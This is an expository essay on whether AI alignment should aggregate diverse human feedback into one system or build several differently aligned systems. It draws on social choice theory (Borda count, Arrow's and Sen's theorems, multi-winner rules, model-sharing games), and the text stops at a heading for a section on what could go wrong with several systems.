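# Wesley Holliday and co-authors on building one aggregated AI or several differently aligned AIs

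## What do Holliday and his co-authors ask, and what do they say?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Developers do much of this work by asking people which behaviour they prefer, and people give conflicting answers. Developers can combine everyone's preferences by some rule and build one AI on the result, a *single aggregated system*. They can also build several *separately aligned systems*, each trained on the preferences of a different group, so that people who disagree don't have to share one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) discuss this choice in "How Do We Navigate a Multiplicity of AIs?", a short section of *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They raise considerations on both sides and cautiously conclude that it is preferable to avoid AIs whose goals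 compete.

Wesley Holliday, one of the paper's twelve authors, is a professor of philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley. He works in logic and in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision. With Eric Pacuit, another of the twelve, he devised a voting method called Split Cycle, which appears in his publication list, *Social Choice*. He also proves theorems about what no voting method can do, and describes a recent one in *Axioms and impossibilities in the theory of voting* (Holliday 2026). Roughly, no voting rule can meet all four of these demands: a candidate who beats every rival head to head must win; a candidate who loses to every rival must lose; extra voters who rank a candidate first must not turn that candidate from a winner into a loser; and a bounded number of extra voters can always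 break a tie. For any three of the demands, some voting rule in actual use meets them.

The paper grew out of Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI), a workshop held in Berkeley on 6–8 December 2023. Holliday organised it with Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, and Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. According to Open Philanthropy's *University of California Berkeley AI Alignment Workshop*, a philanthropic funder recommended $26,000 for the workshop to bring together specialists in computational social choice and in AI alignment, two communities that had little overlap until then. The 27 listed participants included nine of the paper's twelve authors, all but Bob Jacobs, Stuart Russell and Emanuel Tewolde.

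### How training combines preferences

The paper concentrates on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. For a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, annotators typically pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts people's preferences by giving each response a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

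The scoring step erases disagreement among the annotators. In their survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that standard methods treat conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared truth. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. If 60% of the choices favour y, the gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every annotator finds the responses nearly equal and picks y six times in ten, or 60% of annotators firmly want y and 40% firmly reject it.

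RLHF on feedback from people who disagree is therefore already a form of preference aggregation. Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one collective ranking, score or choice by a stated rule, but in RLHF nobody has stated the rule. Halpern and colleagues identify it for an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score. In that case, Bradley–Terry training produces the same ranking of responses as the Borda count, an old voting rule that awards points for each place in a voter's ranking.

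The choice of rule matters a lot. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives, such as three possible answers from a chatbot.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff first removes the alternative with the fewest first places, which is C with six. Four of those six voters rank A next, and A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head contests, and here the results form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B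 wins.

Holliday and his co-authors argue that developers should use the methods of social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on questions of fact, and more widely accepted. They concede that naive aggregation can produce inconsistent results, a familiar problem since Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, but reply that social choice theorists discovered the problem and have the tools to handle it. In one of their proposals, a jury, rather than the single annotator of ordinary RLHF, ranks the responses to each prompt. An explicit voting rule merges the jury's rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking.

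Most of the paper is about building a single aggregated system well. The authors briefly raise the possibility of several systems in the introduction, where they warn that ad hoc methods may create a basis for conflict between groups of people or between the AI systems that represent them. They return to this possibility in the ninth section, just before the conclusion.

### The argument about a multiplicity of AIs

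That section opens with a group voting on where to have dinner. If they disagree sharply, it can make sense for them to eat in different places, so that a minority doesn't have to go somewhere they really dislike. In a restaurant vote that the paper uses earlier to make a different point, 52% choose a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. In that case, a majority vote would deny nearly half the group their first choice, while splitting up would give everyone theirs. The authors suggest that it may likewise make sense to create multiple AI systems, for instance to recognise strong variations between and within cultures.

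Holliday and his co-authors describe two ways of dividing people into groups. In *ex ante grouping*, people are divided before their feedback is collected. For example, each country might make a system from the feedback of its own citizens. In *ex post grouping*, everyone's feedback is collected first, and people whose preferences fit together are then grouped. Holliday and his co-authors connect this second task with the study of representation in voting theory.

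In a slightly different case, one system is already in place. A group of people believe it serves them badly, so they pool their resources and build their own. Holliday and his co-authors refer here to cooperative game theory, which studies, among other things, when a group can do better by breaking away from a common arrangement.

Holliday and his co-authors identify three drawbacks of splitting. It may divide people unnecessarily, as it can with a dinner party. It may also be unworkable where it does not match existing social structures. For example, the US federal government may want one system that affects all its citizens, and adopting two would be "tantamount to splitting the country in two". Finally, AI systems, unlike restaurants, may have to interact, so systems with different goals might come into conflict.

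The authors think research on cooperative AI may help with such conflict. This young field studies how AI agents with different goals can reach outcomes that are good for all parties. But the authors close by suggesting that it may be best to look for a way to "completely avoid having multiple AIs with competing goals". Failing that, developers could at least make the systems less likely to clash.

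Holliday and his co-authors hedge that ending twice ("might be best", "see if we can") and attach a fallback to it. Their concern there is with systems whose goals clash, so it doesn't rule out two countries training separate systems that differ only in manners, or in what they treat as polite or relevant. They offer no test for when a disagreement is deep enough to justify a split, and they don't weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. Their position paper sets out a research agenda, and here they raise considerations without trying to settle them. In the conclusion they add that social choice could help determine "which systems we build in the first place", so people could also decide collectively how many systems to build.

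### What "several AIs" can mean

The phrase covers at least three arrangements, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

Holliday and his co-authors discuss separately aligned systems, such as each country making one from its citizens' feedback or a dissatisfied group creating its own. Because these systems are trained on different feedback, the models themselves differ, regardless of who uses them.

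A *personalised system* is one underlying model that behaves differently for each user. Another of the paper's proposals contains most of what is needed to build one. Holliday and his co-authors propose training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a given response to a given prompt. Developers would run it for a large sample of imagined people who together represent the population, then combine the predicted ratings into a single score. If a developer instead used only the rating predicted for the current user, the result would be a personalised system. The authors mention personalisation in a figure caption as a subject for future work, but they do not discuss it in the section on multiplicity.

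In the remaining arrangement, every user has an agent that acts on their behalf, and all the agents run on the same model. For example, a landlord and a tenant might each send an agent to negotiate the rent. The agents would have the same training but pursue opposite goals because their instructions differ.

Later research often tests personalised systems or per-user agents, presumably because both are much cheaper to set up than a separate training run for every group. This work addresses only part of the paper's question. Experiments with per-user agents can show what happens when AIs with different goals meet, which is the last danger Holliday and his co-authors name. They show little about whether a group benefits from having its own feedback shape its own model. Experiments with personalised systems can help answer that question and show how much disagreement one model can accommodate,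 but if each user only talks to a chatbot, they don't test the interaction between systems that worried the authors.

### Whose views these are

The argument is the joint work of twelve people, and nothing in the paper attributes the section on multiplicity to any one of them. Conitzer is the corresponding author, and his name comes first because the list is alphabetical. The section cites work close to his own research. He works at Carnegie Mellon's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, and he co-wrote one of the two works cited there on cooperative AI and the one cited on coalitions and representation, but attributing the section to him would still be a guess. A month after the workshop, Conitzer (2024) also gave a talk on which humans get to provide feedback and how to weigh them against each other when they conflict.

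Readers may have come to associate the paper with Holliday simply because the announcement from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), names only Freedman and Holliday, introducing them by their links to the centre.

Holliday and his co-authors took the same position in the preprint and the conference version, including the preference they close with. The differences in this section are only in tone. In the preprint they hoped that cooperative AI might keep interactions between systems "from going horribly wrong", while in the published text they write that it may help ensure that these interactions "do not result in adverse outcomes".

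No talk, interview or later paper has come to light in which Holliday answers the question in his own name. The Berkeley meeting became a series, with further workshops in October 2024, in Detroit in May 2025 and in Paris in February 2026. The closest he comes to addressing the question is in Holliday (2025), *Call for Submissions*, a message inviting papers for Paris that Conitzer and Heitzig also signed. Its suggested topics included "Standardization vs individualization, cooperation vs competition", as did the list for Detroit. This shows only that the organisers regard the matter as open for research. None of the talk titles in the *Preliminary Programme for Thursday February 26 @IASEAI (UNESCO building)* is about building one AI or several.

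Holliday had a different subject in Paris. Heitzig (2026), in *Call for participation*, announced a talk by Holliday and the Oxford researcher Sonja Kraiczy on aggregating people's safety preferences for AI systems. In a September paper from the same project, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy, Holliday and three colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should accept at all, given what each member finds acceptable. They would exclude an option if too few people accept it, if it burdens some minority disproportionately, or if a decisively better option exists. Under the rule they favour for protecting minorities, a united group of 20 people in a population of 100 can rule out up to a quarter of all the options, whatever the other 80 report.

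That gives a dissatisfied minority a veto within the shared arrangement, which the diners in the restaurant example lacked, and so weakens one motive for leaving it. It leaves open how many systems to build. Dong and colleagues leave the choice among the accepted options to a later stage, and a society could make that choice once for everybody or let different groups choose differently inside a common boundary.

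## Does disagreement by itself give a reason to build several systems?

In the 23-voter example, the Borda count elects C, instant runoff elects A and ranked pairs elects B. A developer can adopt any of these rules and train one model on the result, so the developer does not have to build three AIs. But the developer still has to choose a rule, and more feedback from these voters wouldn't settle which one, because their ballots are already complete.

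### The rule developers already use

Developers who train a reward model in the standard way have in effect chosen the Borda count, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted share of wins against a randomly drawn rival equals its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so ranking responses by score ranks them by their actual share of wins, which is what the Borda count does. Here C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20, the same numbers as their Borda points.

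If the scores are centred on zero, C gets about 0.12, B 0.06 and A −0.17. The reward model then predicts that 51% of people prefer C to B, although 13 of the 23 voters, or 57%, prefer B to C. The next stage of training can magnify this small gap in scores. In the ideal case, it multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. A model that was equally likely to answer B or C before this stage would end up 1.8 times as likely to answer C as B if β is 10, and about 18 times as likely if β is 50.

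The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and unrestricted scores, but these conditions often don't hold in practice. Many developers keep only which answer the majority preferred in each pair, so the rule ends up counting how many pairs each answer wins. In the example, each answer wins one pair, so all three tie. Real reward models also have to compute their scores from shared features of the responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under this restriction, a model can give the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers to another.

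The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies, which Conitzer and colleagues consider an important flaw for chatbots. Suppose the chatbot produces answer B twice in slightly different words, and every voter ranks the paraphrase just behind the original. With four options, a first place earns three points, a second two and a third one. B now wins with 47 points to C's 35 and A's 32, although every voter still ranks A, B and C in the same order as before. Language models often produce such paraphrases. Researchers have proposed a fix that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, and it works within a single system.

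### Arrow's theorem and the paper's reply

One might hope for a rule with no such faults. Kenneth Arrow showed that the hope fails for a short list of demands, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states as follows:

- The rule can handle any combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
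- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how people order x and y. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With two or more people and at least three alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. Conitzer and colleagues respond by weakening the last one, independence, and continuing to aggregate. In their view, the general lesson of research since Arrow is that rules that keep independence end up with dictators, oligarchies or people with vetoes.

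Without independence, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Nine of the 23 voters rank B first, C second and A third (BCA). Suppose two of them submit BAC instead. C drops to 23 Borda points, B stays at 24 and A rises to 22, so B overtakes C even though nobody has changed the order of B and C on their ballot. The two voters have helped their favorite win by misreporting their view of A. For this reason some theorists want to keep independence. Others reply that it excludes relevant evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election. Under independence, a rule could not use voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

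Developers could also ask annotators to grade each response, say from "excellent" to "terrible", rather than only rank the responses. Ordering responses by their median grade satisfies the corresponding versions of all five demands, at least when the number of annotators is odd. This only helps if annotators mean roughly the same thing by the same grade, which is hard to expect when they come from different cultures. Still, despite Arrow's theorem, a developer can choose among several workable rules for a single system, each with a known defect.

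### Mishra's case for a family of models

Abhilash Mishra reaches the opposite conclusion in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), which Conitzer and colleagues cite in a footnote as an application of Arrow's theorem to RLHF. He argues from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule is uniquely right for training an AI democratically, so developers should publish the rule they use. This is good advice however many systems they build. He then uses a theorem about personal rights to argue that developers should give up on universal alignment and build "a family of aligned models" for particular tasks and groups.

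The theorem is due to the economist Amartya Sen. In *The impossibility of a Paretian liberal*, Sen (1970) wrote that if you want pink walls in your home, society should let you have them even if most people would rather see them white. He proved that if a rule gives at least two people the final say over one such choice each, it cannot both handle every combination of preferences and always respect unanimous preferences. Mishra infers that a democratically trained model can protect the private preferences of at most one person. His example is a student who doesn't want a classroom chatbot to use language the student considers racist.

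Neither theorem supports the step from one model to a family of models as well as Mishra suggests. Arrow's theorem holds for any group of two or more people whose preferences are unrestricted, so if a developer divides a population into 50 such groups, it applies to each of them. A careless division can even create more majority cycles. For example, a developer could pick four separate trios from the 23 voters, each with one ABC, one BCA and one CAB voter, and each trio would have its own majority cycle.

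Splitting removes the difficulty only when the people within each group are sufficiently alike, and they can be alike in the relevant way while still disagreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby wants it warm. Each of them likes the porridge less the further it is from their favourite temperature. Preferences with this shape are called single-peaked. When an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same scale, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins, which here is warm porridge.

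With three options, single-peakedness requires that one of them, the middle one, is nobody's last choice. The 23 voters fail this test, since 11 put A last, eight put B last and four put C last. If the four who put C last, the ABC voters, leave and build a system that answers A, then C is nobody's last choice among the remaining 19, and it beats B by 10 to 9 and A by 15 to 4. In this case the split removes the cycle, because the remaining voters' preferences are single-peaked. Some evidence suggests that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, in which case they might not need to split.

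The bears' vote involves no paradox, yet Papa and Mama would both be better off with their own pots, because a shared pot gives each of them only their second choice. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the restaurant vote, which has only two options, but splitting up still gives more people what they want. The real argument for several systems is that some people lose a lot under a shared one, and we can't measure that loss from Arrow's theorem or from the mere fact that people disagree.

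Sen's theorem looks more promising for Mishra, since separate systems seem to let each person decide the matters that are theirs alone. But Mishra's example does not produce the theorem's conflict between individual rights and unanimous preferences. It has two raters and three possible statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that its agenda is complicated. The order he derives from individual rights is the second rater's own ranking, and it respects the one preference the raters share.

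A small change produces a real conflict between two people even though they already have separate AIs. Suppose Maria supports the party and Jonas thinks it is fascist. There are three possibilities: only Maria's AI calls the party fascist, only Jonas's does, or neither does. Maria would most like neither to do so. If one must, she would rather it were hers, because she would ignore it, whereas Jonas would be encouraged by it. Jonas would most like Maria to hear it, would next like to hear it himself, and least wants both AIs to stay silent. Each decides what their own AI says, so Maria keeps hers silent and Jonas has his call the party fascist. Yet both would prefer that only Maria's AI did so.

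Separate systems guarantee the rights here but violate the unanimous preference, as Sen's theorem implies. The conflict disappears if people care only about their own AI. That is plausible for the tone or length of answers, but much less so for political persuasion, medical rumours or help with a crime. Where it is plausible, one shared system with settings for each user would protect the rights just as well as separate systems.

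### Between one system and many

A single model can give different people different answers. Language models already choose their words partly at random, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that this could serve fairness on controversial questions, where any fixed answer leaves something out. Social choice theorists have a standard way to set the odds, called a maximal lottery, which is a random choice that no single answer or other random choice beats on average in head-to-head votes. For the 23 voters, it gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11, and C, the Borda winner that ordinary RLHF would favour, 1/11.

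There is also a practical argument for the lottery. Halpern and colleagues compare rules by the worst-case ratio of the average satisfaction under the best possible choice to the average satisfaction under the rule's choice. Let η measure how closely annotators' answers follow their real preferences. When η is large, this ratio can be η or higher for the Borda winner, but it is never much above η/2 for the maximal lottery. No rule that learns from one comparison per annotator can guarantee a lower ratio than the lottery does. Still, the lottery is an odd way to treat an individual, who may ask the same question twice and get opposite answers. It is even harder to accept when the lottery chooses an action that can't be undone.

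A model can also present several answers at once. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using multi-winner voting, which selects several alternatives to represent the voters, to pick perhaps three responses that the model would list as typical answers. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a varied list is not necessarily representative, since a model can generate many views that few people hold. They found only four studies that tested a model's coverage of views against a defined human population, and none that tested it separately for countries or for groups within a population. A list also suits questions better than tasks, because an AI that books a flight or moves money has to choose one action.

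Personalisation goes further and gives each user a different answer. Training a separate model for every user would need far more data than any one person provides, so developers typically share one model across users and add a small component fitted to a handful of each user's choices. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalisation from representing disagreement. A system can predict each user's preferences accurately without covering the range of views in the population, and covering that range may not make it suit any particular user. Maria and Jonas could each be happy with a personalised system and never learn from it what the other believed.

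### The case for personal rather than combined preferences

Cristina Gârbacea, a researcher at the University of Chicago, makes the fullest recent argument for this route in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026). Gârbacea argues that combined feedback trains a model for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model becomes direct, and the 40% get a worse product every time they use it. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style is poorly served on all three.

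She uses Arrow's theorem more carefully than Mishra does. She notes that it concerns rankings of separate options, while RLHF fits continuous scores, so the theorem's conditions "do not transfer directly". She takes from it only the idea that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. Most of her case rests on practical evidence. Personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for fitting a model's output to individual users, and engineers can now serve thousands of small per-user components from a single graphics processor. She also cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. A shared model may therefore reduce the disagreement its developers set out to combine.

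Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. This claim is convincing for tone and detail, but it fails wherever people have a stake in what other people's AIs do, as Maria and Jonas do.

She herself considers the related objection that a shared model gives the public one set of standards to inspect and enforce, while regulators could hardly audit billions of systems that all behave differently. Her answer is "bounded personalization", under which a model adapts to its user only within limits that are the same for everyone. She sorts behaviour into three classes.

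| How far to personalise | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise | Mainly affects the user |
| Only with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users, emotionally charged situations | May reinforce harmful patterns, so users need openness, control and a way to object |
| Not at all | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation, content that harms third parties | Affects other people |

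This is a good answer to the worry about auditing, because regulators could check the common limits without examining every user's version. It helps least in the middle class, which contains the hardest disagreements, including the one between Maria and Jonas. Safeguards such as openness and user control don't settle how far the AI should go along with either of them. People will also disagree about where the limits belong, because some will see a topic as value-laden when others see it as a matter of plain fact. Gârbacea proposes to settle the limits through "transparent deliberation and contestable processes". Whatever form these take, they must produce one set of limits for everybody, so even a fully personalised system needs some preference aggregation.

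## How would people be divided among several systems?

If a society agrees on common limits and wants more than one system within them, it has to decide who shares a system with whom. Conitzer and his co-authors mention three ways to do this: developers can divide people before collecting feedback, look for groups in the feedback afterwards, or leave dissatisfied groups to build their own system. They don't discuss a fourth, which is to let users choose among competing companies.

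### Dividing people by country

The paper's example of ex ante grouping is one system per country. The authors cite the Moral Machine experiment as evidence that moral preferences vary between and within cultures. In this online game, players decided whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash, for instance a child or an elderly pedestrian. Awad and colleagues (2018) gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and found three clusters of countries with similar answers. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin American countries. The preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster.

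This is good evidence that moral preferences differ across cultures, but weak evidence for one system per country. Three clusters would suggest closer to three systems. National averages also hide disagreement within each country, and the players were volunteers who came across a website, so they don't represent their populations. Players in all three clusters tended to save more people rather than fewer, so a single system could respect at least part of what they wanted.

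Poland has come fairly close to the paper's example. Six research institutions, funded by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, built PLLuM, a family of 18 open language models, and released the first of them in early 2025. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) explain in *PLLuM* that existing preference data were mostly in English, had unsuitable licences or came from commercial chatbots. They therefore collected Polish preferences, including on disputed questions of history and politics, and added some English data.

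But the feedback did not come from a sample of Polish citizens. About 40% of the annotators were researchers and specialists from the project, and a contractor supplied the rest. Before starting, everyone rated 100 test items, and only those who agreed closely enough with the experts' answers could continue. Controversial questions went only to specially trained annotators at NASK, a national research institute. This screening is a sensible way to exclude careless raters, but it could also exclude careful ones whose values differ from the experts'. A country that collects feedback this way gets a national model without aggregating much of the disagreement among its citizens.

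*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss model of the same name, describes a different approach. The developers asked Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each of 11 principles in a charter, and on average 97.3% of those who took a side agreed. The developers then used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model to score possible answers to controversial questions by how well they followed the charter, and trained Apertus on the scores. So the residents approved the principles, but a foreign model applied them. People agree much more easily that a chatbot should prevent harm than on what that requires in a particular case.

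*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports an experiment in which varying the raters' demographics and varying the method of handling their disagreements both changed how the trained models behaved. Dividing people by country would determine whose feedback counts for each system, but developers would still have to decide how to combine that feedback.

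### Finding groups in the feedback

For ex post grouping, a developer can use multi-winner voting to choose systems rather than answers. Conitzer and his co-authors use their 23 voters only to compare ways of ranking single alternatives, but the example is easy to extend. Suppose A, B and C are three possible AI systems, and each person uses whichever available system they like best. A person contributes two points if that system is their first choice, one if it is their second and none if it is their last.

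| Systems built | People with their first choice | Second choice | Last choice | Points out of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 13 | 4 | 25 |
| A and B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| B and C | 15 | 8 | 0 | 38 |
| A and C | 14 | 9 | 0 | 37 |
| A, B and C | 23 | 0 | 0 | 46 |

C is the best single system because it is an acceptable second choice for 13 people. The best pair, however, is A and B, because giving both groups of supporters the system they want is better than keeping the compromise. A developer who already runs C and adds one system can reach only 38 points, so the order of decisions matters. Building the two systems with the highest Borda scores also yields only 38 points.

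The second system adds 15 points and the third only six. If each system cost the equivalent of ten points, two systems would be best, with a net score of 20, compared with 15 for one and 16 for three. This scoring method is the Chamberlin–Courant rule, a standard multi-winner rule. Like any rule that maximises a total, it can neglect a fairly large group if others gain enough.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that protects such groups. A set of k alternatives is *locally stable* if no more than 1/k of the voters prefer any one outside alternative to everything in the set. The idea is that any group that makes up more than 1/k of the population and agrees on an alternative has a claim to one of the k places. All three pairs in the example pass, because the largest group without its favourite is the nine B supporters when the pair is A and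 C, and nine is less than half of 23. Local stability is therefore a minimum standard and doesn't identify the best pair.

Haghtalab and her co-authors also show that a developer may be unable to tell whether a set of systems meets this standard, even with plenty of feedback. They compare two populations that rank six language models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. An ordinary leaderboard puts a, b and c on top, the three models that the 40% like least. This set is not locally stable, because the 40% make up more than a third of the population and all of them prefer f to all three. The second population consists of ten equal groups with different rankings, each with a, b or c as its favourite, so the same top three serves everybody well.

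Yet in both populations, for every pair of models, 60% of people prefer the one that comes earlier in the alphabet. So pooled comparisons can't show whether people need different systems, and collecting more of them wouldn't help. The developer needs to know which answers come from the same person, or at least from the same kind of person.

This is another reason for developers to adopt Conitzer and colleagues' proposal to train a model that predicts ratings from each person's characteristics. Those characteristics could also reveal a cluster like the 40%, but only if its members share a recorded trait, such as age or country. Otherwise the developer has to ask each person several questions and keep that person's answers together.

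Haghtalab and colleagues designed a method that does this. The number of comparisons it needs from each person grows roughly in proportion to k. They prove that, with high probability, at most about 16/k of the population will prefer any given outside alternative to the whole chosen set. For 16 systems or fewer, that limit is at least about 100% of the population, so the proof offers little to a society that wants to build two or three. In simulations, the method did far better than its guarantee.

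One of these simulations used data from LMArena, a website where people vote on answers from two unnamed models. The researchers took the 20 highest-ranked models and created artificial users whose rankings of them clustered around the rankings for the 20 largest prompt categories. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the ordinary leaderboard's top four and top five failed the test of local stability. With more variation within categories, only the top five failed, and with the most variation, no set failed. Two rankings based on the new method passed at every length. But the clusters reflect what people use a model for, so the result supports offering specialised models more than it supports dividing people by their values.

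Once a developer has found groups, it can train a separate reward model for each without having to build separate systems. Halpern and colleagues point out that a developer can deploy these models in several ways, for example by choosing among them at random within one system, which keeps the answers varied over repeated use.

### When a group leaves

Cooperative game theory has a test for whether a dissatisfied group would gain by building its own system. An arrangement is in the *core* if no group could break away and make all its members better off. Local stability is a related idea in which each 1/k of the voters is entitled to one alternative.

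A group that leaves gets a model closer to its own preferences but has less data to train it on. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, analyse this trade-off for organisations such as hospitals, which can combine models each has trained on its own patients. One of their numerical examples also applies to human feedback. Suppose three groups each want a model that matches their average opinion on some question. Two small groups have five ratings each and a large group has 25. Individual ratings have a variance of 10 around their group's true average, and the true averages have a variance of 1 across groups.

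A group's expected squared error then has two parts. The noise part is 10/N, where N is the number of ratings in the pool. The mismatch part comes from the other groups' ratings. It is the sum of the squares of those groups' rating counts, plus the square of their combined count, all divided by N². If all three groups share a model, a small group's mismatch is (5² + 25² + 30²)/35², or 1.265.

| Arrangement | Small group: noise | Small group: mismatch | Small group: total error | Large group: total error |
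|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 | 0.400 |
| Small groups together, large group alone | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.400 |
| One model for all | 0.286 | 1.265 | 1.551 | 0.408 |

A small group is better off in the shared model than alone, because the extra data remove most of the noise. But the large group's ratings pull the model towards its own opinions. The two small groups do better still if they leave together, so one model for all is not in the core. The large group's error also falls slightly when they leave. The large group would most like to share with just one small group, but that small group's error would be 1.72, so the small group prefers to stay with the other small group. The only stable arrangement is two models, one for the small groups and one for the large group.

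Donahue and Kleinberg prove that when groups have equal amounts of data, the outcome depends on how many ratings each group has. The threshold is the variance of individual ratings divided by the variance between groups, which is 10 in this example. Below it, only a single shared model is in the core, and above it, only complete separation is. Splitting therefore becomes more attractive as each group provides more ratings or as groups disagree more. When there are small and large groups, some arrangement always exists in which no group would gain by moving on its own to a coalition that would accept it, but several groups may still gain by moving together. Donahue and Kleinberg leave open whether the core can be empty when groups come in many sizes.

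Their results are different when groups can adapt a shared model. If each group blends the shared model with one of its own, no group gains by leaving alone, though several small groups may still gain by leaving together. If each group can also decide how much weight to give every other group's model, everyone does best by staying, because a group can set any of those weights to zero and so get anything that leaving would offer. On this account, a minority with unusual preferences needs a good personalised system more than a separate one.

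Real groups may leave more often than this suggests. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, a group knows how much data it has but not how unusual its opinions are, whereas people usually abandon an AI system because they know it doesn't suit them. The proofs cover estimating averages and linear regression, which are much simpler than training a language model. They also leave out the cost of training and any distrust of whoever runs the shared system.

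### Letting users choose among companies

Most people already choose among AI products from several companies, and nobody assigns them to a group. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether this can serve a user well even if no company shares her interests. They imagine a doctor choosing among medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. These biases cancel out across the companies, so the average of their interests matches the doctor's. If every AI served her badly, serving her perfectly would benefit the companies on average, so at least one would gain by doing so. Competition therefore gives her roughly what a perfectly aligned AI would.

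Four of the five authors extend the argument to many users with different preferences. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, compare companies that can treat each user differently with companies that must offer everyone the same "anonymous" model. Openly downloadable models such as PLLuM and Apertus are anonymous in this sense. The results depend on two conditions, which need to hold only approximately and only for some of the companies:

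- Under *Weak Market Alignment*, a company's interests are a sum of separate parts, one for each user's actions. Each user's interests are a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of the parts that concern her.
- Under *Strong Market Alignment*, a company's interests are themselves a weighted sum of the users' interests, with no negative weights, and every user counts for at least one company.

With personalised models, the weak condition is enough for each user to do about as well as with a perfectly aligned AI that has the information those companies share. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where no company can gain by changing its models while the others keep theirs. But the weak condition can leave every user with almost nothing if the models are anonymous.

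A small version of their counterexample shows why. Ana and Ben both need to know the same fact. One company gains a point if Ana learns it and two points if Ben doesn't. Its rival gains a point if Ben learns it and two points if Ana doesn't. If each company must treat both users alike, both companies stay silent, because silence earns each of them two points and telling the users earns one. If the companies can personalise, one tells Ana and the other tells Ben. Both users are better off, and each company gets one point instead of two.

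The strong condition restores the guarantee for anonymous models if companies can reveal everything they know. Even then, a single new user with conflicting interests can remove the guarantee for everyone else. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee when a new user joins.

Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions with answers from demographic groups and from language models, to test how realistic the conditions are. They treated the groups as users and the models as companies. A weighted mix of models matched a group's answers better than the best single model did, and the match improved as they added models. People who described themselves as very conservative were the hardest political group to match. Errors were about 30–40% larger under the strong condition.

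This is encouraging about the variety of models available, but the models in the test weren't competing for users. The theorems concern what a developer gains from users' decisions, and a model's survey answers reveal little about that. The theory also assumes that users can tell which AI serves them best, and that they care only about the results of their own choices, which isn't true of Maria and Jonas.

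## What could go wrong with several systems?

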